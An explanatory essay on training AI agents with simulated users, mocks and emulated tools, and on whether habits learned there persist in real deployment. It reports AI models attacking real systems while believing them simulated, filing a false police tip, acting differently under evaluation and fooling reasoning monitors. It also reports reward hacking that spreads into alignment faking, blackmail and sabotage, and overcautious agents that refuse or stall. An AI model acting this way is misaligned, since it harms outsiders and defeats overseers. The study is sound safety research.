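Even the internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because on most restarts it kept attacking. When questioned later, the early Claude Opus 4.6 described the target as built for the exercise 79% of the time and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise the other 21%, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*.

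These cases all involved the same testing company, Irregular, which ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* also names in connection with incidents at OpenAI and Meta, so they are weak evidence about how often models make such mistakes elsewhere. The models had also been told to attack something, unlike a refund agent.

### Later cases, with and without a false premise

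In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfiguration can't explain what happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

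Anthropic's September assessment had the same difficulty. In a simulated version of the software-package incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A simulation can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

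Some later cases involved ordinary web forms instead of hacking. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg, describes an Anthropic report on these incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website to send a false tip about a murder, claiming to remember a man who fitted the description. Claude agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considers these incidents less serious and their real consequences minimal. They resemble what the carelessness hypothesis predicts, since submitting a form on a cloned website has no real consequences, but the account doesn't establish what the agents thought they were doing.

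### Is consequence-free training the cause?

None of these studies isolates consequence-free training as the cause of carelessness. The closest experiment is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company trained a large model on 80 real training environments where an agent could earn reward by cheating. In later simulations with emulated tools, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

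That is good evidence that flawed rewards can make a model more willing to do harm to complete a task. But the experiment varied whether cheating was rewarded, not whether harm had consequences. An environment can make cheating impossible and still have no consequences for a misdirected receipt.

Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement-learning transcripts but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the environments didn't directly reward such reasoning. Adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it on a separate test. So the mix of training environments affects the reasoning, but it isn't clear which feature of the mix is responsible.

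Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of an agent on the refund desk and penalizing only one for misdirected receipts. They would then give both copies new cases, some with convincing signs that the customers are real and others with signs of a test. If the unpenalized copy asks for confirmation less often than the other even when it believes the customers are real, it has learned a habit of skipping confirmation. If it asks less often only when it notices signs of a test, the difference comes from its judgment of the situation.

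### Making care worthwhile

A penalty for side effects is the most direct remedy, but its size also sets how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p and otherwise causes irreversible harm. If success scores 1, harm scores −L and doing nothing scores 0, the agent gains by acting only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With ClawsBench's worst score of −1, acting has a higher expected score than doing nothing when the agent is more than 50% sure its action is correct. If the worst score were −9, the threshold would be 90%, so an agent that is 85% sure would do nothing. When the possible harm is a misdirected receipt, the agent would then turn away many customers it could have served correctly.

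Penalizing agents for undoing an action discourages them from guessing when mistakes are reversible. Suppose two payments fit the customer's description, and looking up the right one lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points because of the step limit. An agent that refunds one at random is wrong half the time and has to reverse the refund. Guessing earns more reward on average if reversals carry no penalty, but looking up the payment earns more if the penalty exceeds 0.04 of the reward for success. The mock should not let agents undo actions that are irreversible in reality, such as sending an email.

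The episode could also continue after the refund, with a later message from the stranger who received the receipt or a complaint from the customer. But a reward that discounts later turns will shrink the penalty. With the discount of 0.8 per turn that worked best for Qian and colleagues, the penalty for a complaint ten turns after the refund has 11% of its original value. To have the same effect, the 0.4 penalty from the receipt example would have to be about 3.7.

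Developers can directly reward agents for asking for confirmation or refusing, but an agent will overuse whatever earns a bonus. Some agents in ClawsBench were too cautious. GPT-5.4 had a low rate of unsafe actions partly because of its refusals after the mocks' authentication warning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberated without ever acting in 6.8% of its OpenClaw runs. The shop could require confirmation only before actions that are hard to reverse, and include cases where confirmation is unnecessary, such as when a customer has just typed her email address. An agent that asks her to confirm it should lose a little reward.

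An environment also needs a working exit, or it can't teach an agent to stop. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it eight times. It began looking for other targets only when it couldn't leave. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it.

Penalties do less to correct an agent's mistaken belief that its situation is simulated. Anthropic's guidelines for testers recommend phrasing limits in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the environment is set up incorrectly, whereas a false claim gives the agent a reason to doubt whatever it sees.

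A more ambitious remedy is to make the agent behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, says it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that progress is hard to measure. According to Anthropic's audit, awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the published results give little indication of whether this awareness made the model more or less careful.

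The agent's explanations must also not affect the penalty. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. At the refund desk, the penalty should therefore depend on where the receipt went, which the program can check in the mock's outbox.

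## Do habits learned in simulation persist with real users and services?

After deployment, the refund agent keeps what it learned from the simulated customer and the mock payments service. It may have learned, for example, to resend a refund after every timeout, or to guess payment references instead of looking them up. With real customers, such a habit can cause harm, only waste effort, or never appear because the agent no longer encounters what triggered it.

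| What happens | Example at the refund desk | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| The habit persists and does harm | The agent resends a refund that had already gone through, and the payment is large enough for both | As many resent refunds as in training, and money paid twice |
| The habit persists and wastes effort | The agent resends the refund, and the real service refuses the duplicate | As many resent refunds as in training, extra errors, correct payments |
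| The habit disappears | The agent guesses references only when they look like pay_1042, and the real ones are random | Few guesses, which return if the references follow the old pattern again |

Developers can't tell these cases apart from the success rate alone. It may fall just because real customers are harder to serve, or hold steady while the shop pays some people twice. Developers have to count how often the habit occurs and record what follows each time. They also need a comparison agent that never trained in the flawed simulation, because the model may have had the habit before that training.

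An agent may keep part of a habit when the real service lacks the cue that triggered the rest. For example, an agent might learn in simulation to enter any refund amount and then copy the correct one from the mock service's error message. If the real service accepts the first amount, the agent has no correction to copy but still guesses, and customers get the wrong refund.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, use the same metric on both sides of the sim-to-real gap, so training changes it by

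gap after training − gap before training = gain in simulation − gain in reality

Suppose training raises an agent's score in simulation by 20 points. The training was useful if the agent's score with real users and services also rises by 20, however far apart the two scores were at the start. If the real score doesn't rise, the agent learned something that only works in the simulator.

### An experiment with 283 people

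Suh and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the choice of simulated user matters to real people. They trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. The judges, the scoring rubric and the algorithm (GRPO) stayed the same, and only the simulated user changed. Four simulated users, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model, took part in the main comparison:

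- a basic role-played user, prompted with a short description of its goal
- a role-played user whose opening message came from a real conversation
- a role-played user with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient one
- a trained user simulator, fine-tuned on what people wrote in WildChat

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chatted with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

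The assistant trained with the basic role-played user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so people had no detectable preference between the two. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the role-played user.

Participants often described the assistant trained with the role-played user as thorough and cleanly structured, but also stiff and full of bullet points. It may have learned a style that pleased some people and annoyed others, which could explain the tie. But Suh and colleagues didn't count how often that style appeared, so training may instead have changed little that people cared about.

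The study with people left out the assistants trained with the two more realistic role-played users, but Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations and judged by language models. The assistant trained with the basic role-played user had a win rate of 55.4% against the untrained assistant. Real opening messages raised this to 59.9% and personas to 61.3%, while the WildChat simulator reached 68.4%. Unlike the study with people, WildBench may favour the WildChat simulator, because the benchmark's conversations come from the same collection as the simulator's training data, though from a different part.

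The WildChat simulator's advantage over the basic role-played user was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on tasks with a correct answer depends mostly on the assistant's problem-solving ability, while success on open-ended tasks depends on how it responds to the user. A refund request has a correct outcome, but whether the agent finds it can depend on what it asks the user.

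CollabLLM also trained its assistant with a role-played user, and the assistant raised the satisfaction of real people writing documents. The tie in the human study therefore does not show that role-played users are useless for training. CollabLLM started from a larger model, and its reward included a comparison with a target document. Either difference might explain the better result.

### Scores with unfamiliar simulated users

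Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with every simulated user, including a second simulator that was trained on later WildChat conversations and wasn't used to train any of the assistants. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100.

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with WildChat simulator |
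|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with basic role-play scored 88.5 with its own training user and 72.9 with the WildChat simulator, a gap of 15.6 points. About half of that gap existed before training, since the untrained assistant also scored 7.6 points lower with the WildChat simulator. The rest arose because training raised the assistant's score by 20 points with its own user but only 12 with the WildChat simulator. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator gained at least 20 points with every user.

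The cross-simulator test ranked the assistants in the same order as people did. But the assistant trained with basic role-play gained 12 points on the test, while people saw no improvement. The choice of judges may partly explain this difference, since the same two language models gave the rewards in training and the scores in this test. An assistant that had learned to get high scores from those judges would have kept that advantage with any simulated user.

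With the WildChat simulator as the user, the difference between the assistants also grew as conversations went on. Rewards fell in later turns for both, but faster for the assistant trained with role-played users and real openings than for the one trained with the WildChat simulator. With a role-played user, the difference stayed roughly constant. It also tended to grow in the study with people, but the estimates for single turns are imprecise. Short tests may therefore miss some of the harm from training with an unrealistic user.

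Training with a small user simulator that had learned from human messages improved the assistant more than training with a much larger model prompted to play a persona. With simulators trained on WildChat, the assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant on WildBench was 67.9% at 7 billion parameters, 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. With personas, it was 60.0% when a newer 14-billion-parameter model played the user and 63.3% when a 32-billion-parameter model did.

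These results may not carry over to agents that handle refunds. The assistants were small and used no tools, and everyone wrote in English. The participants judged only writing they could read, whereas a refund agent also changes records that the customer can't see. Suh and colleagues also warn that a simulator trained on WildChat would struggle with τ-bench's long instructions, because it learned to write messages from only a short goal and the conversation so far.

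### From cloned websites to live ones

Skills learned on cloned websites can carry over to the originals. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built clones of four sites and had an agent based on GPT-5.4 complete tasks on them. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate the agent's successful attempts and tested the model on the live sites. They compared it with a model trained only on a small number of attempts from unrelated sites.

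| Live site | Success without the clones | Success after training on the clones |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 tasks, which would mean that training on the clones added about 15 successes, even though the live sites had different layouts, advertisements and delays. Some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind, because the model trained on the clones saw more examples in total.

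This is better evidence about useful skills than about exploits. The model learned by imitating attempts that had passed checks for correctness, efficiency and asking permission before irreversible steps, so it had little opportunity to discover shortcuts of its own. In the live tests, the software answered the agent's questions with a fixed instruction to continue without taking any irreversible step, so the tests couldn't reveal a habit such as paying twice.

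Two other projects report success on live sites. *WebFactory* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter agent trained in synthetic environments on 90 tasks across three live platforms. The agent completed 53.4% of them, compared with 20.4% for its baseline, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. In the 24 hours before the test, the researchers checked by hand that each task was possible, so that out-of-stock items and redesigned pages would not count against the agents. *WebHarbor* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with reinforcement learning in 153 controllable web environments, and the agent became competitive with leading open-source agents on live-web benchmarks.

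None of these results measures the size of the sim-to-real gap, because that requires testing the same tasks in simulation and on real services. The full version of Awadallah and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 71.8% of held-out tasks on six clones, and in 86.6% and 63.4% of tasks on two live-web benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. The two live-web scores differ from each other by more than either differs from the clone score, so comparing scores on different tasks can't isolate the effect of simulation.

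Failures on live sites are also hard to interpret. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how ready online shops are for agents, notes that an agent can fail because the site doesn't allow an action or lacks information the agent needs, as well as because of the agent's own limits. It also notes that later studies on live sites found agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested.

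Live testing is also expensive and noisy. *ClawBench* (2026), which is unrelated to ClawsBench, has 153 tasks on 144 live platforms, and its costs limit how often each test can run. Its language-model judge agreed with people on about 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs but only 85% of GPT-5.4's. This uneven error rate could hide a real gap of several points or create a false one.

Agents trained with a real service can also be fragile. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced a sandbox distance calculator with a live driving-distance service in both training and testing. The retrained agents were sensitive to the same disturbances as agents trained in the sandbox, such as errors and empty responses. But a distance lookup only retrieves information, so this result is weak evidence about how agents would handle actions that change something, such as payments.

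Some habits cause trouble only when the users change. Liu and colleagues describe agents that understand a request in Chinese and pick the right tool, but fill in its parameters in Chinese when the tool expects English. In the figures they cite, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. If every simulated customer writes in English, tests would miss this problem.

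### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, simulates a vending business. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real one, an automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

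In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The shopkeeper now had better tools for research and stock-keeping, and prompts told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But the model was still easy to manipulate. After one employee falsely claimed that his whole department had voted for a name for the shop's AI chief executive, the model announced that another employee had been elected the actual chief executive.

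The chief executive, another Claude-based agent, was meant to curb the shopkeeper's generosity. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Part of the generosity had moved to refunds and store credits, so counting only discounts would have overstated the decline.

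Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. If so, a habit from training persisted in a real business and cost it money. But Anthropic had not trained the models to run a shop, so the project doesn't test whether habits from a simulated shop persist. It also doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement, because the models, tools and prompts all changed, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts.

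Anthropic says that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far" because real deployment exposes a model to a much wider variety of situations. It doesn't compare the same model's performance in simulation and deployment using a common measure, so the size of the performance difference is unknown.

### Habits that spread beyond their training tasks

A habit can also appear in situations that training never included. *AgentRobustBench* compared two 3-billion-parameter agents trained with the same code, one on clean examples and one on examples with typos, misleading tool descriptions and duplicate tools. Neither trained with tools that failed at run time. Yet when tools did fail, the agent trained on disturbed examples recovered about 27% of the accuracy that the other lost. The paper attributes this to more persistent retrying. The benchmark gives full credit for retrying with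 the correct tool, but an agent that did the same at the refund desk could pay a customer twice.

Exploits can spread in the same way. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models which learned to cheat in a small test environment also cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and less often on harder problems from LeetCode. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model only to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming the tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. This suggests that learning to exploit a compliant simulated customer may make an agent more likely to exploit a lenient mock, and vice versa, though nobody seems to have tested that.

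In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat in coding environments later misbehaved in very different ways. The models pretended to accept their training goals, cooperated with malicious requests and sabotaged safety research. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the work as taking place in a production training setting.

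In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the main result. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to earn reward, and the prompt hinted at how. As a control, they trained the same model in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed. They ran each condition five times.

By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. They also scored higher for misaligned behaviour in simulated scenarios unrelated to programming. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase.

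These scenarios contained no faulty tests to exploit, so removing a loophole doesn't guarantee that its effects disappear. However, the experiment pushed the model towards blatant cheating, and both the scenarios and the judge were artificial. An agent that learns to skip a payment lookup may not learn such a general habit.

Jose and Stastny also confirmed that the wording of the training prompt matters. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but did not become more misaligned elsewhere. They mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from such prompts. Models trained beforehand on documents that presented cheating as acceptable became more misaligned than models given no remedy.

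Even where a prompt prevents wider misbehaviour, it leaves the original habit in place, so the agent at the refund desk would still resend refunds. Repairing the environment removes the incentive for the habit. *MiMo-V2.6* describes using a "hack agent" to search the training environments for exploits, closing the ones it found, and repeating the search until it found no more. Exploits that the hack agent missed can still remain.

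Developers have begun to trace misbehaviour to flawed environments. In an Anthropic experiment, a model trained in 80 environments that rewarded cheating attacked simulated outside systems more often. But no published study seems to have traced a specific harmful habit in a released agent to a specific fault in a simulated user or mock service.

### The missing experiment

To test directly whether a habit persists, researchers could train matched agents on a flawed simulator and a repaired one, then count how often each agent shows the habit on a real service. Either the order-number or the duplicate-refund example would work. The steps below use the second, in which an agent resends a refund after a timeout without first looking up the payment.

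1. Researchers prepare two mock payments services that sometimes time out after recording a refund. In the flawed one, a second refund overwrites the first. In the repaired one, both refunds count.
2. They train five agents on each mock, with the same starting model, tasks, simulated customer and number of steps.
3. They test all ten agents on both mocks and on a real test service. A program between the agent and the service occasionally withholds a response after the service has processed the refund.
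4. They count how often each agent resends the refund without looking it up, and what happens to the money.

The training tasks must include payments large enough to cover a second refund. Otherwise the repaired mock would reject the duplicate and the final data would still be correct. The agent would then not be penalized for resending, and both groups could learn the same habit.

Suppose the agents resend blindly after these shares of timeouts:

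| | Flawed mock | Real test service |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained on the flawed mock | 90% | 46% |
| Agents trained on the repaired mock | 2% | 2% |

Persistence could then be measured as

persistence = difference between the groups on the real service / difference on the flawed mock

In this example, the ratio is (46 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 0.5, so half of the habit persists. A value near 1 would mean that changing the service made almost no difference, and a value near 0 would mean that the habit had almost disappeared. The researchers could look for the trigger by restoring one feature of the mock at a time, such as the wording of its timeout message, and checking whether the rate returns to 90%.

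The number of training runs matters as much as the number of refunds, because two runs of the same training can produce different habits. If all five agents from the flawed mock resend more often than all five from the repaired one, there is a 1 in 252 probability of that ordering arising by chance. Comparing only one agent from each mock could not separate the mock's effect from variation between runs, even with thousands of refunds.

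A payments company's test mode may differ from the live service, so researchers should repeat some of the cases with small real payments between their own accounts. A similar experiment could train one agent with a simulated customer who answers vague questions and another with a customer who doesn't, then count the vague questions each agent asks real people.

Existing studies contain parts of this design. Suh and colleagues varied the simulated user and tested with people, but measured preferences instead of a particular habit. Jose and Stastny compared flawed and repaired environments, but tested only in simulation. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared agents trained on raw synthetic websites with agents trained on verified ones. The full method, including verification, raised success by 6.2 points on WebArena-style tasks, 14.2 on WebShop and 16.5 on MiniWoB++. But these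 benchmarks also use simulated sites, and the method appears to have changed the rewards as well as the websites.

### Staged release and deployment logs

A shop can't wait for this experiment before using an agent, but it can limit the damage from undiscovered habits. At first, the agent could propose refunds for employees to approve. Later it could issue small refunds alone, and then larger ones. The shop should log what the agent proposed as well as what the employee approved. Otherwise, when an employee corrects a wrong amount, the ledger shows only the corrected figure, and the habit stays hidden until the agent is issuing refunds without review.

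Each stage has to be long enough to reveal rare harm. If a habit causes a wrong payment in one of every 500 refunds, a trial of 300 refunds has a 55% chance of showing none, and a trial of 1,500 has a 5% chance. The early customers should also differ from one another. In Project Vend, employees tried less often to trick the shopkeeper after months of testing, so Anthropic brought in reporters from the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free.

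Real conversations can also improve the simulator. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining it on people's conversations with the latest agent, because a changed agent creates situations the old data don't cover. They also propose starting simulated conversations from the middle of real ones and continuing for only a few turns. By the simulation lemma, an error of 0.01 per step can shift the expected reward by up to 0.26 over 30 steps but only 0.05 over five. However, with so few turns, an agent may not learn to ask a question that helps ten turns later.

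The logs don't record everything that went wrong. A customer who gives up may leave without explaining why, and one who receives two refunds may not mention it. So the shop needs to compare the conversations with bank statements, complaints and later corrections. Rewarding the agent directly for satisfied customers would bring back the incentive to hide failed refunds.

Even after the shop finds a habit and repairs the mock, further training may not remove the habit quickly, because GRPO needs groups in which the attempts differ. If the agent resends blindly in 90% of attempts, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one attempt that does something else, but if it resends blindly in 99.9%, fewer than 1% of groups do. In the second case, the shop would do better to return to an earlier version of the agent, or to train it on examples of looking up the payment before resuming GRPO.

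## When should training use real services, mocks or emulated tools?

Before training starts, the shop has to decide what will answer the agent's calls to the payments service. It can use a test account with the real company, a coded mock, or a language model that emulates the service. It can also mix them, for example by using a coded mock for payments and a language model for everything else.

| | Real service, isolated test account | Coded mock or clone | Emulated tools | Mixture |
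|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | High if calls cost money or resets need staff | Low, after a high building cost | Moderate, since every call needs a model | Depends on the shares |
| Speed | Slow, because of rate limits and delays | Fast, with many copies in parallel | Depends on the emulator's size | The slowest part can hold up a training step |
| Reset | Difficult, and some records may be permanent | Exact, from a saved copy | Easy, with a fresh prompt | Each part needs its own reset |
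| Breadth of tools | Only services that grant access | One service at a time | Any tool with a description | Broad |
| Correctness of state | High, though a test mode may skip live checks | Exact where the code is right | Often wrong after a change | As good as the part that holds the data |
| Exploitable faults | Few | Consistent, so easy to learn | Varied, and some depend on the agent's wording | A trick learned in one part may fail in another |
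| Legal limits | The provider's terms, and privacy law | Limits on copying a service | Terms of the model that writes the responses | All those of its parts |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Real if the isolation fails | None without internet access | None without internet access | Only from the real part |

Li and colleagues' survey of language-based simulators ranks sources of training data from live environments to fully invented ones, and finds that the less realistic sources cost less. This holds for setup costs, but once a coded mock is running, it can be both cheaper per episode and more accurate than an emulator. The choice therefore depends partly on how many episodes are needed.

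### An illustrative cost calculation

Let F be the fixed cost of building an environment, c the cost of each episode, n the number of episodes, s the share that earn a reward, and q the share of rewarded episodes that would fail in reality. Then

cost per truly successful episode = (F / n + c) / (s × (1 − q))

The inputs below are invented for illustration, and s is 50% throughout. A language model wrote the code for the generated mock, and nobody checked it against the real service. The mixture is 20% emulated episodes, 79% episodes on the checked mock and 1% episodes on the test account.

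| Option | F | c | q | Cost per true success, 10,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test account | $3,000 | $0.60 | 1% | $1.82 | $1.27 | $1.22 |
| Checked mock | $10,000 | $0.05 | 5% | $2.21 | $0.32 | $0.13 |
| Generated mock | $1,500 | $0.05 | 15% | $0.47 | $0.15 | $0.12 |
| Emulated tools | $500 | $0.10 | 30% | $0.43 | $0.30 | $0.29 |
| Mixture | $13,500 | $0.066 | 10% | $3.14 | $0.45 | $0.18 |

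The 30% for emulated tools has some basis in data. Tang and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter judge with rule-based labels on 410 attempts, and 28% of the attempts it passed were wrong according to the labels. They also checked by hand 20 of the model's own attempts that the rules had failed, and half were correct, so the judge's true error rate may be lower than 28%. But the test didn't cover errors in emulated tool responses, which would make more rewarded episodes fail in reality.

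Setting the costs of the mock (m) and the emulator (e) equal gives the number of episodes at which the mock becomes cheaper:

n = (F_m(1 − q_e) − F_e(1 − q_m)) / (c_e(1 − q_m) − c_m(1 − q_e))

For the checked mock, this is (7,000 − 475) / (0.095 − 0.035) = 108,750 episodes. *Agent World Model* (2026), which generates coded environments for training, runs 1,024 environment instances in each training step. At one episode per instance, the checked mock would break even with emulation after about 106 steps. The generated mock would break even after 12,500 episodes, or about 12 steps.

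The result is sensitive to the emulator's price. If an emulated episode cost $0.05 instead of $0.10, the checked mock would need 522,000 episodes to break even with the emulator.

Generating tasks has become cheap. ClawEnvKit produced 1,040 task environments in 18 hours for $80 in model fees, whereas Li and colleagues estimate that writing 104 by hand takes 208 hours. Most of the generated tasks ran on an existing library of mock services, and comparing those mocks with the real services would add to the cost.

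The formula treats a falsely rewarded episode as merely wasted. On that assumption, the comparison hardly seems worth paying for, since the checked mock becomes cheaper than the generated one only after 1.4 million episodes. But training also reinforces whatever the agent did in a falsely rewarded episode. If finding and undoing what the agent learned later costs $0.50 per false reward, the cost per episode rises by 0.50 × s × q. The checked mock then becomes cheaper than emulation after about 53,000 episodes and cheaper than the generated mock after about 236,000.

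The formula also holds q constant. If the agent can exploit a fault, q rises during training, so the advantage of an accurate mock is probably larger than calculated here. The mixture is never the cheapest option because it includes the cost of all three set-ups. It can still be worth using for its breadth and its independent test, which the formula omits.

### What developers say they used

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, lists four groups of agent tasks used for reinforcement learning: 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 software-engineering tasks, 5,908 tasks that use a code interpreter, and 4,417 general tasks such as planning a trip. The first three groups use real tools. Only the general tasks, about 5% of the total, run in synthesized environments. Each group's share of episodes or computing time may differ from its share of tasks.

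The 95% figure covers searches, which only read information, and code run in containers, which uses the same interpreter a programmer would use but affects no one else. It doesn't mean that DeepSeek trained its model on live business services. The general tasks, which most resemble the refund desk, are all synthesized. None of the prompts in any group came from real user interactions.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes heavier use of emulation. The company collected more than 3,000 real tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software, and generated over 20,000 more. A simulator answered the tool calls, updated its state after each one, and varied the outcomes to include partial failures. A language-model judge kept only the successful attempts, and the model learned by imitating them.

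Moonshot cites cost, complexity, privacy and limited access as reasons not to rely on real environments. But it acknowledges that simulation has limited fidelity, so it used real sandboxes where authenticity mattered most, particularly for coding. Its system could run over 10,000 of these sandboxes at once for reinforcement learning in software engineering. *MUA-RL* (2025), a method for training agents that talk to users, gives much the same reasons for emulating tools. It prepares its starting examples with both emulated tools and real MCP servers.

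Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a different approach for each training stage. Before reinforcement learning, the developers turned tutorials and other written instructions into invented tool-use conversations, which gave the model a wide variety of tasks. They added examples from lightweight Python environments to keep the data logically consistent. For reinforcement learning, they used generated code with databases, along with real sandboxes for programming. Their system can run up to 32,000 environments at once.

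*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a dataset that used real services to select which tools to emulate. The developers crawled a registry of MCP servers, probed the tools with realistic inputs, and kept those that returned real data and needed no enterprise purchase or private key. The training conversations then ran against emulated versions of those tools. The emulated tools are therefore based on software that exists, but they probably leave out most payment services, which require an account.

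These reports mostly describe choices without testing the alternatives. DeepSeek did find that reinforcement learning on the synthesized general tasks alone substantially improved a model's results on τ²-bench and two benchmarks of MCP tools, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. An earlier model that had reinforcement learning only in the search and coding environments did not improve on these benchmarks. The two models differed in other ways, but the result suggests that training with real tools for one kind of task can't replace training with synthesized tools of the kind the agent will use.

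### Generated code as a middle course

Most of the synthesized environments in these reports are programs written by language models. Like hand-written mocks, they keep exact records, but they cost far less to build. *Agent World Model* used this approach to create 1,000 environments with databases, covering areas such as shopping, travel and finance.

DeepSeek's procedure shows how such a pipeline works.

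1. An agent receives a category, such as trip planning, and collects relevant data from the internet into a database.
2. It writes a set of tools as functions.
3. It proposes a simple task, a solution that may use only those tools, and a program that verifies the answer. It revises the solution or the verifier until the solution passes.
4. It makes the task harder in stages and adds tools when the existing ones no longer suffice.

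DeepSeek then had its model attempt each task up to 100 times and kept the tasks it solved at least once, which left 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 62%. The filter removes impossible tasks, but it would keep a task that the model can pass only by exploiting a bug.

Meituan's pipeline starts from the tools instead. It builds more than 60 tools for each of over 20 domains, and turns more than 95% of its designs into working code. For each task, it picks tools that can run in sequence, fills the database so that the sequence works, and then writes the request. This makes every task solvable, but at the refund desk it could easily leave out requests that the agent should refuse.

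*Agent-World* (2026) mines its databases from the web, on the grounds that the web already holds plenty of structured data, and tests each generated tool. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), EnvScaler focuses on complicated dependencies between pieces of data and uses two agents to filter its environments. AgentScaler also turns tools into code with local databases, but its developers used the environments to collect examples for imitation rather than for reinforcement learning.

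Tang and colleagues trained agents with two of these systems and with their own fully emulated method. The table shows their τ²-bench percentages as tasks solved out of 278, across airline, retail and telecom. BFCL is the function-calling benchmark.

| Test | Untrained | Agent World Model | EnvScaler | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, τ²-bench | 53 | 47 | 60 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-bench | 79 | 71 | 70 | 85 |
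| Qwen3-4B, BFCL multi-turn | 32.1% | 30.0% | 38.8% | 35.6% |
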